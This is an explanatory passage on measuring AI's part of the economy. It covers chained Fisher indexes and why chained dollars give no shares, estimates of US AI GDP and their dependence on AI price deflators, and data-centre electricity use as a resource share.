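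### Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher and the chain

A quantity index is a number for how much total output has grown between two periods. Write p for the price and q for the quantity of each good, with a small 1 or 2 for the period, and let Σ stand for the sum over all goods. The three standard formulas are:

Laspeyres: L = Σ(p<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub>) ÷ Σ(p<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>1</sub>)

Paasche: P = Σ(p<sub>2</sub> × q<sub>2</sub>) ÷ Σ(p<sub>2</sub> × q<sub>1</sub>)

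Fisher: F = √(L × P)

The Laspeyres index values both periods' quantities at the earlier prices, and the Paasche index values them at the later ones. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two. In most real data, the three indexes are nearly equal over a short period. For US business investment in the first quarter of 2003, Moulton gets 0.9878 from Laspeyres, 0.9875 from Paasche and 0.9876 from Fisher, a fall of about 1.2 percent by all three.

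The two-sector economy is a much harder test. Between year 1 and year 2,

L = (100 + 10,000) ÷ (100 + 100) = 50.5

P = (1,000,000 + 10,000) ÷ (1,000,000 + 100) = 1.01

F = √(50.5 × 1.01) = 7.1.

Total output has grown fiftyfold, by 1 percent, or about sevenfold, depending on the index. Output as households value it, the Y of the constant-elasticity formula, nearly doubled, from 100 to 198, so none of the three figures is right. The sevenfold figure, from the Fisher index, is a compromise between the other two but is still much too high.

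Chaining removes most of the error. Instead of comparing the start directly with the end, statisticians calculate a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiply the results together. Each link uses only prices that applied at the time, or very nearly. Suppose that AI-run output grows at a steady percentage rate on its way from 100 to 10,000, and that statisticians observe prices and quantities at equal intervals along the way:

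| Number of links | Growth of total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1-fold |
| 2 | 3.3-fold |
| 4 | 2.3-fold |
| 10 | 2.03-fold |
| Continuous | 1.98-fold |

With ten links, the chained index is close to the growth of Y, and with continuous updating it matches exactly. The growth figure also no longer depends on the choice of base year. BEA switched to chained Fisher indexes in 1996 for these reasons.

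### Why a chained total has no parts

A chained index gives only growth rates, but many users want dollar amounts. BEA therefore picks a reference year, sets real GDP equal to nominal GDP in that year, and applies the chained growth rates forwards and backwards from there. The results, called chained dollars, look like ordinary sums of money, so people add, subtract and divide them and get wrong answers.

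In the two-sector economy, total spending in year 1 was 200. With year 1 as the reference year and continuous chaining, total output in year 2 is 1.98 times that, or 396. Care output is still 100 because its quantity has not changed, while AI-run output is 10,000. Dividing each by the total gives care a "share" of 25 percent and the AI-run sector a "share" of about 2,500 percent. Subtracting AI-run output from the total to find the size of the human-run sector would give minus 9,604.

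This happens because the weights used to calculate the total's growth kept changing. An extra unit of AI-run output counted for as much as a unit of care early on, but only one ten-thousandth as much by the end. The 10,000 in the AI-run sector's own line is still calculated by valuing every unit at the year-1 price.

The discrepancies are smaller in real data, so the mistake is harder to notice. Whelan found that the sum of the 24 component series of US equipment investment, in 1992 dollars, matched the chained total in 1992 but was 15 percent above it in 1998 and 46 percent above it in 1960. He also calculated that the US economy excluding computers grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1996 to 1998, against 3.8 percent for the whole economy, so computers added 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP instead gives growth of only 2.1 percent for the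 rest of the economy, which raises the apparent contribution of computers to 1.7 points. Using the same subtraction to separate AI from "everything else" would understate the growth of the human-run remainder.

Dividing chained-dollar figures has the same problem as subtracting them. Whelan reports that real investment in information-processing equipment, divided by the chained total for all equipment, rose from 7 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 1998. The equipment's share of actual spending rose only from 22 to 34 percent. According to BEA's notice *Did You Know?*, chained-dollar levels give accurate growth rates but are a poor guide to relative importance, especially for components such as computers, whose relative prices have changed a lot. BEA's *Glossary* warns against calculating any shares from chained-dollar estimates. Moulton recommends calculating shares in current dollars, meaning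 the prices of the day.

Mistaking a chained-dollar ratio for a share can greatly affect a political argument, as US manufacturing shows. *Assessing Trends in Real Shares*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, plots manufacturing's nominal share of GDP next to its chained-dollar ratio. The nominal share falls over the decades, while the ratio stays roughly level, because the prices of manufactured goods fell relative to other prices. Readers who took the ratio for a share could conclude that manufacturing had kept its place in the economy. A defender of the human-run sector could use the same error to argue that the sector is losing ground, since its relative price is likely to rise and its chained-dollar ratio would then fall relative to its nominal share.

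Econbrowser does accept one use of the ratio, which is to compare growth from a common starting point. By that test, counting from 1960, manufacturing most recently fell behind GDP in 2014. In the two-sector economy, care did not grow while total output grew by a factor of 1.98, so care's volume relative to the total fell to 0.505 of its original level. This is correct as a comparison of growth, but multiplying 0.505 by care's original 50 percent share gives the false share of 25 percent again.

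BEA publishes each component's contribution to growth, and contributions do add up. Whelan calculates that information-processing equipment accounted for 51 percent of the growth in real equipment investment from 1960 to 1980 and 63 percent from 1980 to 1998, though its share of spending was far smaller in both periods. In the two-sector economy, the AI-run sector contributes all of the growth even while 99 percent of spending goes to care. A contribution measures change, so a large sector that stays the same size contributes nothing, even if it is very important to people.

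### When growth slows because there is more of everything

Chaining gave the right answer for total output in the two-sector economy because its households all divide their budgets in the same way, however rich they are. Economists call such preferences homothetic. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that real people's preferences aren't homothetic, since a very rich person spends a smaller part of their budget on basic food than a starving one. Trammell argues that without homothetic preferences, real GDP has no necessary connection with how well off people are.

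One of his examples starts with an economy that produces only food. Output grows by 5 percent a year, and so does real GDP. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1 percent a year once there is a noticeable number of them. People are better off, since they have music as well as all the food they would have had anyway. But as food becomes more plentiful, people care less about having more of it, and a growing share of spending goes to quartets. Real GDP growth therefore falls towards 1 percent. If the quartets then disappear, real GDP can only fall, and the economy ends up with exactly the food it would have had without them but a lower real GDP. Official real GDP therefore depends on the economy's past as well as on what it produces now.

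Trammell's 2025 essay applies this to full automation. At first there is one good, and its output grows by 2 percent a year. Then a technological advance fully automates its production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years productivity in both goods grows by 30 percent a year, and people put all of the extra capacity into the second good, which by the end accounts for 66/67 of spending. After that, output of the first good doubles every year, while productivity in the second stays constant. Each doubling halves the value of a unit of the first good, so its share of spending stays at 1/67, and real GDP grows by 100 ÷ 67, or about 1.5 percent a year, which is slower than before automation. If nobody had invented the second good, growth would have risen to 100 percent a year, but people would have been much worse off.

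The 2026 essay goes further and describes an economy in which every good gets cheaper at an accelerating rate until it is free, with different goods becoming free on different dates. People take as much as they want of the free goods and spend their money on those that are still scarce. At any moment, a good whose quantity grows twice as fast as another's has half as large a share of spending. These spending weights cancel the acceleration, so real GDP grows at a constant rate for ever. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can now open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for nothing, so readers' money goes to new books. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, similarly shows that if a constant number of new goods appears in each period, measured real GDP can keep growing without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people get.

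GDP is usually defended on its record. Countries with higher GDP are better places to live, and decades of higher GDP have been better than decades of lower GDP. Trammell accepts both facts but argues that they can't show which of two possible futures would be better, because they only compare places and periods along the path that history took. He imagines a series of possible goods in which the first grows by 5 percent a year, the second by 5 ÷ 2, the third by 5 ÷ 3 and so on. If people invent the first n, long-run growth is 5 ÷ n percent, so each further invention makes people better off but lowers growth. Countries with higher GDP would still be more prosperous in that world, and later decades would still be better than earlier ones.

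Jess Riedel, in a comment below Trammell's 2025 essay, objects that automation has little to do with the result. The second good could have existed all along, too unattractive for anyone to buy, and growth would still have slowed once people had enough of the first. On this view, people's preferences cause the slowdown, so there is no particular reason to expect AI to bring it on, and past growth remains a fair guide. Riedel expects rapid growth as long as some people have goals without an upper limit, such as exploring other galaxies. The disagreement is partly about whether full automation would create new kinds of goods or only speed up production of existing ones. It seems likely to do both, but the historical data don't show how quickly the new goods would become plentiful.

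In 2025 Trammell said that his example was not a very strong reason to expect slow growth, and in 2026 he gave even odds that real GDP growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate, with a very wide range on either side. He put the chance that some good in fixed supply holds GDP back permanently at about one in three, and named "the human touch" as one candidate. He added that banning human labour would remove that obstacle and let measured growth explode, though people would be worse off. Similarly, in the two-sector economy, a chained total that leaves care out grows a hundredfold, while one that includes it doesn't quite double.

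This is a problem for anyone who judges the human-run sector by whether it keeps up with GDP. Suppose AI-run output doubles again after year 2, from 10,000 to 20,000, while care stays at 100. Because care now has 99 percent of the weight, chained GDP grows by only 0.5 percent. Care seems to be almost keeping pace with GDP, even though it hasn't grown and the other sector has doubled. As care's share of spending rises, GDP growth gets closer to care's own growth, so the test ends up comparing care mostly with itself.

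### Could old prices be better after all?

Fixed weights have some appeal because the problem comes from weights that change. A reader of the 2025 essay quotes John Wentworth, who argues that real GDP would look smooth even after an enormous jump in AI, because it would be calculated with prices from after the jump. Wentworth prefers GDP at 1960 prices as a guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960.

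Trammell replies that if somebody found a very cheap way to make caviar, and a car that ran on it, GDP at this year's prices might grow enormously without the world looking strange to anyone. Riedel makes the same point about transistors. One cost around 1,000 dollars in 1949, and at that price today's output of transistors would be worth vastly more than everything else in the world put together. Measuring output at old prices does show that something has changed enormously, but not whether that thing is important.

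Valuing output by what it would cost to buy today's basket of goods doesn't help either, as Riedel notes, because the good whose production grows slowest comes to dominate the result. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Charles Jones, 2026) tries to avoid quantity indexes altogether by inferring how well off people are from what they will pay to reduce their risk of dying. It finds that Americans' lifetime wellbeing may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling by conventional methods. But the same method shows a fall of more than half if the correct interest rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt. Even a firmer result would measure the welfare of people in general and would not show which sector provided it.

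Trammell concludes that no single measure will do and that the choice of variable should depend on the question. For instance, he suggests energy consumption as a measure of how fast people are using up the physical resources available to them.

### Counting one thing at a time

Real measures are reliable when they follow one sector over time. BEA recommends them for showing how output has changed, and gives the example of US business investment in information technology, which rose 5.1 percent in 2003 after falling 4.7 percent in 2002. A volume index for care would correctly show no growth between year 1 and year 2, which nobody could learn from the nominal share. When the state dismisses half the carers and doubles the pay of the rest, the nominal share stays the same, but the volume index falls by half if patients get half as much care.

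Such an index still needs weights, because a human-run sector would contain nurses, teachers and judges, whose services have different prices. But the difficulty is much smaller than before. If all these services depend on human time, their prices should tend to rise together, and a Laspeyres and a Paasche index will then give nearly the same growth. A large gap between the two would indicate that relative prices inside the sector have shifted, and that its real growth also depends on the choice of prices.

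The human share of output can be measured without prices when both sectors provide the same service in the same units. If surgeons do 60,000 of a country's 100,000 hip replacements and AI-run clinics do the rest, the human share is 60 percent, whatever the operations cost. If surgeons do 50,000 out of 125,000 five years later, the human share has fallen to 40 percent. A statistics office could publish similar series for deliveries, court judgments or hours of teaching, but to average them into one figure for the economy, it would need prices again to decide how many deliveries are worth one court judgment.

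The count also relies on the units being alike. If the clinics take the simple hip operations and leave the difficult ones to the surgeons, the share of operations understates the share of surgical work that people do. The problem is worse in translation. Suppose human translators produce a million pages a year and AI systems produce 99 million. The human share is 1 percent of pages, but many of the 99 million may be web pages that were translated because it was free and that nobody will read, while the million may be mostly contracts and novels. Weighting the pages by what buyers pay would separate the two, but the result would again be a share of spending.

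## Putting a quantity on AI output

Statisticians can count hip operations, but AI output has no comparable unit. AI companies bill developers by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis point out in *AI Dark Output* that a million tokens may amount to rubbish, a contract or a new company strategy. A token count is therefore no better a measure of output than a count of translated pages.

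In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the quantity of AI output in the United States from 2023 to 2025. They put AI GDP in 2025 at 251 billion dollars in that year's prices and at 31 trillion dollars in 2023 prices. Both figures describe the same computers doing the same work, so the entire difference comes from the fall in AI prices between those years.

Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works at the Anthropic Institute, which ties him to a company that sells AI output. He and McKelvey say he did this research in his university and think-tank roles. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter, Import AI, that Korinek did most of it before joining. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada, which published the paper without endorsing its views. Many of the inputs are public, so other economists can redo the calculation with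 different assumptions.

### From electricity to dollars

Public data on how much computing AI companies do are scarce, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate it from electricity use. They divide the projected electricity use of AI data centres among the types of AI chip according to what is installed, then use each type's known power draw to calculate how many hours the chips run. They multiply those hours by the hourly cost of renting that type of chip.

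If a data centre draws 14 megawatts and each chip takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, then 10,000 chips are running. At a rent of 2 dollars per chip per hour, they produce 20,000 dollars' worth of computing every hour, even if their owner uses them all. National accountants similarly count the rent that owner-occupiers would have paid for their own homes.

By this method, US spending on AI computing was 37 billion dollars in 2023, 90 billion in 2024 and 219 billion in 2025, growing about 2.4-fold each year. The amount of computing grew faster, more than tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

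These figures are rough. The electricity projections date from 2024, so the 2025 estimate relies on a forecast. Korinek and McKelvey also keep the rent for each type of chip constant over the three years and use the lowest contract price they could find. If rents for older chips fell, the 2025 estimate is too high, but using the lowest price pushes it down. They checked their results against a worldwide estimate based on chip sales. After they adjust for the difference in coverage, the two estimates roughly agree. The growth rates agree less well, since worldwide spending nearly quadrupled in 2024 by the chip-sales method.

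### The price of the same performance

AI companies use computing for inference and training, and each use needs its own deflator. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. Training here covers all the computing that goes into developing models. Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split between the two, based on anecdotal evidence.

For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use prices that Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected for *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Models are grouped into tiers by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Korinek and McKelvey follow the price of the cheapest model in each tier. If the cheapest model in a tier costs 10 dollars per million tokens in January, and a new model with similar scores costs 5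 dollars in June, the price of that performance has halved, even if nobody changed the price of an existing model. They combine the tiers in a chained Fisher index with monthly links. A new top tier joins the index a month after it appears, so its arrival doesn't move the index.

The price per token falls 35-fold a year on this index. But models also use about 2.2 times as many tokens each year to answer benchmark questions, so the price of an answer falls 16-fold a year. Since spending on inference grew about 2.4-fold a year, the real output of inference grew about 39-fold a year.

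For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two thirds a year. If the amount of computing triples in a year and each unit becomes nearly three times as effective, effective computing grows almost ninefold.

Korinek and McKelvey report that total AI production grew by 2,290 percent in 2024, the plain average of 3,798 percent for inference and 782 percent for training. A plain average is in effect a Laspeyres index, so it favours the product whose price is falling faster. A Fisher index of the same two series gives about 1,750 percent. Korinek and McKelvey do use a chained Fisher index for AI GDP.

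### The island

To get from production to AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island that trades with everyone else. The island imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. Training counts as investment, because it creates a model that the island will use later. AI GDP is the value of the island's final products minus its imports. (Chips count both as investment and as imports, so buying them leaves the total unchanged.)

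| Billion dollars, current prices | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 | 45 | 110 |
| AI services | 28 | 68 | 164 |
| Minus electricity | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minus labour | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 42 | 102 | 251 |
| Real AI GDP, 2023 prices | 42 | 1,132 | 31,213 |

The line for AI services is the cost of the computing used for inference multiplied by 1.5, not recorded revenue. The markup is based on what is known about AI companies' profit margins. Most of the labour line is a provisional 10 percent of the same computing cost.

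The nominal total does not depend much on how computing is divided between training and inference. Nominal AI GDP in 2025 would have been about 207 billion dollars if all computing had gone to training, and about 295 billion if it had all gone to inference. The real growth figure is much more sensitive to the split, because training output grew about 78-fold over the two years and inference output grew about 1,500-fold.

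### Under 1 percent, or more than everything

US GDP was roughly 28 trillion dollars in 2023. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), it grew in current prices by 5.3 percent in 2024 and 5.1 percent in 2025, reaching about 31 trillion. Nominal AI GDP therefore rose from about 0.15 percent of the economy to 0.8 percent.

At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 is larger than the entire US economy of 2023. It is also larger than the US economy of 2025 at those prices, about 29 trillion dollars, so AI's "share" would be more than 100 percent.

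Part of the reason is that chained figures don't give shares. Another part is that most AI output is an input to something else, as the following example of a law firm shows. The firm buys AI services for 10 and sells legal work to households for 100. A year later it still spends 10 on AI and still sells the same legal work for 100, but the price of AI has fallen 16-fold. (The AI supplier buys no inputs.)

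| | Year 1 | Year 2, own prices | Year 2, year-1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's sales | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI services it buys | 10 | 10 | 160 |
| Law firm's value added | 90 | 90 | −60 |
| AI supplier's value added | 10 | 10 | 160 |
| GDP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At year-1 prices, the AI supplier accounts for 160 percent of GDP and the law firm for minus 60 percent, even though the clients have received exactly what they did before. If the firm is human-run, treating these figures as weights implies that people's contribution is negative.

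The example assumes that clients gain nothing from the better AI. At the other extreme, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed straight into final products, they would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, which they call an upper bound. Measured growth was 2.8 and 2.2 percent in those years, so the true figure could change growth statistics substantially, but nobody knows where in the range it falls.

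The 31 trillion values the AI output of 2025 at 2023 prices. AI companies also could not have earned that much, because the bill would have exceeded the national income. Dividing the island's nominal GDP by a general price index instead gives a measure of what it could buy from everyone else. The Bureau's index of prices paid by US buyers rose 2.4 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025, so the island's 251 billion was worth about 239 billion in 2023 dollars. By this measure AI GDP grew 5.7-fold in two years rather than 744-fold. Korinek and McKelvey compare the gap to what trade economists call immiserizing growth, in which a country produces much more of its export but gets so much less for each unit that it gains little.

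### Most of the 31 trillion comes from the deflator

If the price of AI output falls by a factor of f each year, dividing 2025's nominal AI GDP of $251 billion by the price index gives $251 billion × f² in 2023 dollars, because the fall compounds over two years.

| Yearly fall in the price of AI | AI GDP in 2025, 2023 dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 trillion |
| 5-fold | 6.3 trillion |
| 10-fold | 25 trillion |
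| 11.2-fold | 31 trillion |
| 16-fold | 64 trillion |

Korinek and McKelvey's own total implies the 11.2-fold fall in price, which combines the 16-fold fall for inference with a slower one for training. AI GDP exceeds the 2023 economy only if the price falls more than about 10.6-fold a year. If the price falls 5-fold a year, AI GDP is less than a quarter of that economy.

Korinek and McKelvey say that growth would still be extraordinary even if they had somewhat overstated the improvement in quality. They are right about growth, because real AI GDP would still grow about twelvefold a year if prices fell fivefold a year. The comparison with total GDP is much more sensitive to such an overstatement.

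Published estimates of the price fall differ widely. Demirer and colleagues find that models with the performance of the best models of 2023 became about 1,000 times cheaper over two and a half years. The price per token therefore fell about 16-fold a year, less than half the 35-fold rate that Korinek and McKelvey's index gives from the same source. The estimate evidently depends on which tiers are chosen and how they are averaged. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* gives a fall of about 90 percent in 16 months, or 5.6-fold a year, for performance at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That rate would put AI GDP in 2025 at about 8 trillion.

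All of these prices are for a fixed level of performance. According to Demirer and colleagues, the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant because buyers moved to better models. Dividing by that price would leave AI GDP at 0.25 trillion. This figure is too low as a measure of quantity because it ignores all improvement in the models, but it is closer to what buyers experienced than a figure based on the price of a model most of them had stopped using.

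The index also follows the cheapest model in each tier. Open-source models, which any company with suitable chips can run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores, yet they handle less than 30 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. Buyers who pay ten times as much for a similar score presumably see a difference that the benchmarks don't measure. The price of what these buyers want may be falling more slowly than the price of the cheapest model.

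A price per completed task would be more useful than a price per token, and the adjustment for longer answers is a step towards one. But Korinek and McKelvey take the 2.2-fold figure from benchmark questions. A system that spends hours writing and testing software may use far more tokens than one that answers a question. If tokens per task grew 7-fold a year, the 35-fold fall in price per token would become a 5-fold fall in price per task.

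The market that supplies the prices is also small. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses' spending on direct access to AI models reached 8.4 billion dollars by mid-2025, about a twentieth of the 164 billion that Korinek and McKelvey impute to AI services for that year. OpenRouter is only one part of that market. Many of its customers are young companies, and nearly half of its recent usage is in programming. Prices for a search engine's AI summaries or a bank's fraud detection could have moved quite differently. Korinek and McKelvey must also assume that AI companies' profit margins stayed stable, since they estimate spending from the cost of computing but deflate it with the prices customers pay.

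There is also no official index to use instead. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) write in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the US accounts have no product category that contains only AI, though they distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking. Government agencies don't collect prices specifically for AI products either. The three Bureau economists suggest building an account for AI from private data and company reports. Their colleagues have built such an account for the digital economy, which came to 10 percent of US GDP in 2022.

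*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) uses existing industry figures. Measured by value added, technology industries contributed about 40 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, but those industries also produce a great deal unrelated to AI.

### Better scores and free answers

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) objects to Korinek and McKelvey's results because a benchmark can show that a model solves harder problems but not that anyone needs them solved. Users may value more speed and power up to a point and care little about further gains, so the value of AI output need not grow by 2,000 percent a year even if its quantity does.

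Demirer and colleagues find that programmers mostly choose models close to the best available, while people who use AI for translation or role-play choose much weaker ones, presumably because those are good enough. Benchmark scores also have no fixed value in money or usefulness, so a rise from 20 to 21 points may be worth more or less than a rise from 60 to 61.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain and that people sometimes use powerful models for simple tasks. They present their figures as a measure of productive capacity, which may not turn into comparable benefits. The 2,000 percent figure is defensible as a measure of capacity, but capacity that nobody has found a use for gives a sector little weight.

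Free services cause the opposite problem, since people may value them highly without paying anything. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. The national accounts record no household spending on AI by people who use the free version. Korinek and McKelvey do include free answers, because the chips that produce them still use electricity. But they value those answers at the cost of computing plus the markup, which may be far from what users would have been willing to pay.

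### Work that moves inside the firm

SemiAnalysis is more worried about AI output that barely shows up in the accounts. In one of its examples, a firm that used to buy a personnel service for 10,000 dollars now does the work internally with 10 dollars of tokens. SemiAnalysis says GDP falls by 9,990 dollars even though the firm gets the same work.

When a firm replaces 10,000 dollars of work from an outside supplier with a 10-dollar AI service, GDP doesn't change if the firm's own sales stay the same. The supplier loses 10,000 dollars of sales, but the firm's value added rises by 9,990 dollars because it buys that much less from others, and the AI company gains 10 dollars of sales. The money moves from the supplier's staff and owners to the firm's owners. GDP falls only if the firm passes the saving on in lower prices and its customers don't spend the difference on something else. Even then,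 real GDP stays the same if the deflator reflects the lower prices.

SemiAnalysis has a stronger case when a household is the buyer. It estimates that the price of drawing up a simple will fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years and that AI could cut it to 50 cents. If statisticians could count wills, they would see a large fall in price and no fall in output. But they usually estimate legal output by dividing lawyers' receipts by an index of lawyers' fees. Once people write simple wills with AI, receipts fall, and the average fee may rise because only complicated cases are left. The statistics then show fewer legal services at higher prices, even though people have as many wills as before.

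Some AI work also replaces no human work. If the price of a scientific literature review falls from 2,000 dollars to 2, people will order reviews that they would never have paid a person to write. The old price would far overstate the value of these extra reviews, but 2 dollars each may be too low if some turn out to be valuable.

SemiAnalysis estimates that tasks current AI could substantially assist or automate account for roughly 1.5 trillion dollars a year in labour costs. It stresses that this is not an estimate of missing output, and says most of the evidence it has collected is about AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

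### If AI competes with wages

Korinek and McKelvey suggest that as AI becomes useful across the economy, buyers will compare its price with the wage of the person who would otherwise do the work, rather than with the price of last year's model. The price of AI could then fall more slowly or start to rise, and growth in output would show up in nominal figures, perhaps suddenly. They consider this an important reason to start measuring AI now, because governments that rely on taxing wages would need warning.

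Suppose a bookkeeper costs a firm 30 dollars an hour, and an AI system can do an hour's worth of the same work with 10 cents' worth of computing at today's prices. If millions of firms want such systems and there aren't enough chips, they will bid up the price of computing, and that work could cost nearly 30 dollars even when AI does it. If chips are plentiful and many companies offer equally good systems, competition will keep the price near 10 cents. So even AI that can replace workers will stay expensive only if computing is scarce or its suppliers have market power.

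The evidence is mixed. Korinek and McKelvey mention that computing prices have been rising and that businesses' use of AI tools is growing rapidly. But Demirer and colleagues count more than 20 companies offering some open-source models, and the number of companies that run models for customers rose from 27 to 90 in roughly the year before December 2025.

AI's nominal share rose while its price fell, which suggests an elasticity of substitution above 1 under the constant-elasticity formula. Korinek and McKelvey's totals imply about 1.3. Computers' share of income, by contrast, fell. The estimate for AI is weak because half of the computing is assumed to have gone into training, which companies pay for before they sell anything, and because the models of 2025 could do things that no model of 2023 could do at any price.

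### Computing is not the same as running things

Even a perfect estimate of AI GDP would not measure the AI-run sector. Suppose AI systems and robots do all the work on a railway and make every operating decision. The railway adds 5 billion dollars of value a year, and the AI uses 20 million dollars' worth of computing. The AI-run sector includes the whole 5 billion, but AI GDP includes only about 30 million before the deductions for electricity and labour. If people run the railway instead and use the same amount of computing to forecast passenger numbers, AI GDP is the same but the AI-run sector is zero.

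Subtracting AI GDP from total GDP therefore doesn't give the size of the human-run sector. For 2025 the remainder is more than 99 percent of the US economy, and it would include a fully automated railway, except for its computing. The ONS account has the same limit.

AI GDP also leaves out the labour of people who work in AI, since the island imports it. The rest is mostly income from chips and models, which goes to their owners. People still run most of the AI industry, so most of the 251 billion dollars came from outside the AI-run sector.

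## Measuring the share of energy and physical resources

A resource share is a sector's part of a physical input such as electricity, land or computing capacity. Its appeal is that physical units don't change over time. A kilowatt-hour in 2025 is the same amount of energy as one in 2023, so comparing an industry's electricity use in those two years doesn't require tracking the price of the cheapest AI model or choosing a base year.

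The Baumol effect doesn't change a resource share either. Suppose each unit of care in the two-sector economy takes 2 kilowatt-hours and each unit of AI-run output takes 1. Care uses 200 of the 300 kilowatt-hours in year 1, or 67 percent, and 200 of 10,200 in year 2, or 2 percent. Care's share of spending in year 2 could be 99 percent or 9.1 percent, depending on the elasticity of substitution. Its share of electricity is 2 percent in both cases, because prices don't enter the calculation.

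### How to calculate a resource share

The first step is to choose which resource to measure. Electricity works well for AI because every chip needs it and meters record how much each customer uses, but it is a poor measure of legal work. By 2027, a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. A firm with 50 lawyers might use less power than that one rack.

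The next choice is whether to measure a stock or a flow. A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the farmland in a country or the servers in its data centres. A flow is an amount over a period, such as the electricity used in a year. News reports can confuse the two. In November 2026 the IEA published a figure for the growth of AI servers since 2020. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the number of servers in place has grown 18-fold, while Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* (2026) reports that shipments have grown 18-fold. These claims differ because the number in place can keep growing even if shipments stay the same every year.

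Stocks and flows also differ because equipment stands partly idle. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) gives the capacity of the world's data centres as 120 gigawatts. At full power all year, they would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). They used 485 in 2025, less than half as much, though partly because some of that capacity opened later.

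The measurer also has to decide whether a sector's share of a resource means the share it uses, owns or legally controls. Suppose a power station sells 60 percent of its electricity to AI-run data centres and the rest to a town. A pension fund owns the station, and a public regulator can order it to disconnect any customer. The AI-run sector has 60 percent of the electricity by use, but none by ownership or legal control. If the data-centre company buys the station, the sector's share by ownership rises to 100 percent, but its share by use stays at 60 percent and the regulator can still have the data centres disconnected.

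Long-term contracts fall between use and ownership. Technology companies sign power purchase agreements, promising to buy a generator's output for years ahead. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the full IEA report, puts data-centre companies' agreements for renewable power at almost half of the sector's electricity use. Tom's Hardware reports that coal and gas supply close to 60 percent of the electricity data centres use. A measure based on contracts would therefore count wind and solar farms that do not supply the data centres at every hour, and miss many of the fossil-fuel plants that supply them.

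### Less than half a percent of the world's energy, half of US growth

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or roughly 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. Their use grew by 17 percent in 2025, to 485 terawatt-hours. In spring 2026 the IEA projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3 percent of world electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published that November, raised the projection to roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That figure assumes the policies governments have already announced.

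Much of this electricity has nothing to do with AI, since data centres also store photographs, stream films and process bank payments. The IEA expects data centres that focus on AI to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030. Rediff puts the increase at 350 terawatt-hours a year. If both are right, these centres used about 175 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 525 in 2030. (This is a rough inference, because the tripling and the 350 come from different editions of the projections.)

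To turn these quantities into shares, a measurer needs totals to divide by:

- World electricity consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026).
- World generation was 32,402 terawatt-hours, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). It is higher mainly because power stations and power lines use up some electricity before it reaches customers.
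- Electricity made up 23 percent of final energy, as Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports. Final energy is everything delivered to users, including petrol and heating gas.
- The United States generated 4,520 terawatt-hours, a figure from TV Yumurí's *La era eléctrica global se consolida* (2026), a Cuban broadcaster's article and not an ideal source. The IEA puts the US share of data-centre electricity at 45 percent in 2024. If that share held in 2025, US data centres used about 218 terawatt-hours.

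| Electricity used in 2025 by | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres worldwide | World final energy | 0.4% |
| AI-focused data centres worldwide | World electricity consumption | about 0.6% |
| Data centres worldwide | World electricity generation | 1.5% |
| Data centres worldwide | World electricity consumption | 1.7% |
| US data centres | US electricity generation | about 5% |
| Data centres worldwide, growth only | Growth in world electricity consumption | about 8.5% |
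| US data centres, growth only | Growth in US electricity demand | about 50% |

The last figure comes from Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. It is more than a hundred times the first, although both describe the same industry in the same year.

Part of the difference is geography, because the United States accounts for nearly half of the world's data-centre electricity use but generates only about a seventh of the world's electricity. The IEA notes that nearly half of US data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters. The industry's share in those places is well above 5 percent.

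The difference between growth and level matters more. A sector's share of growth is

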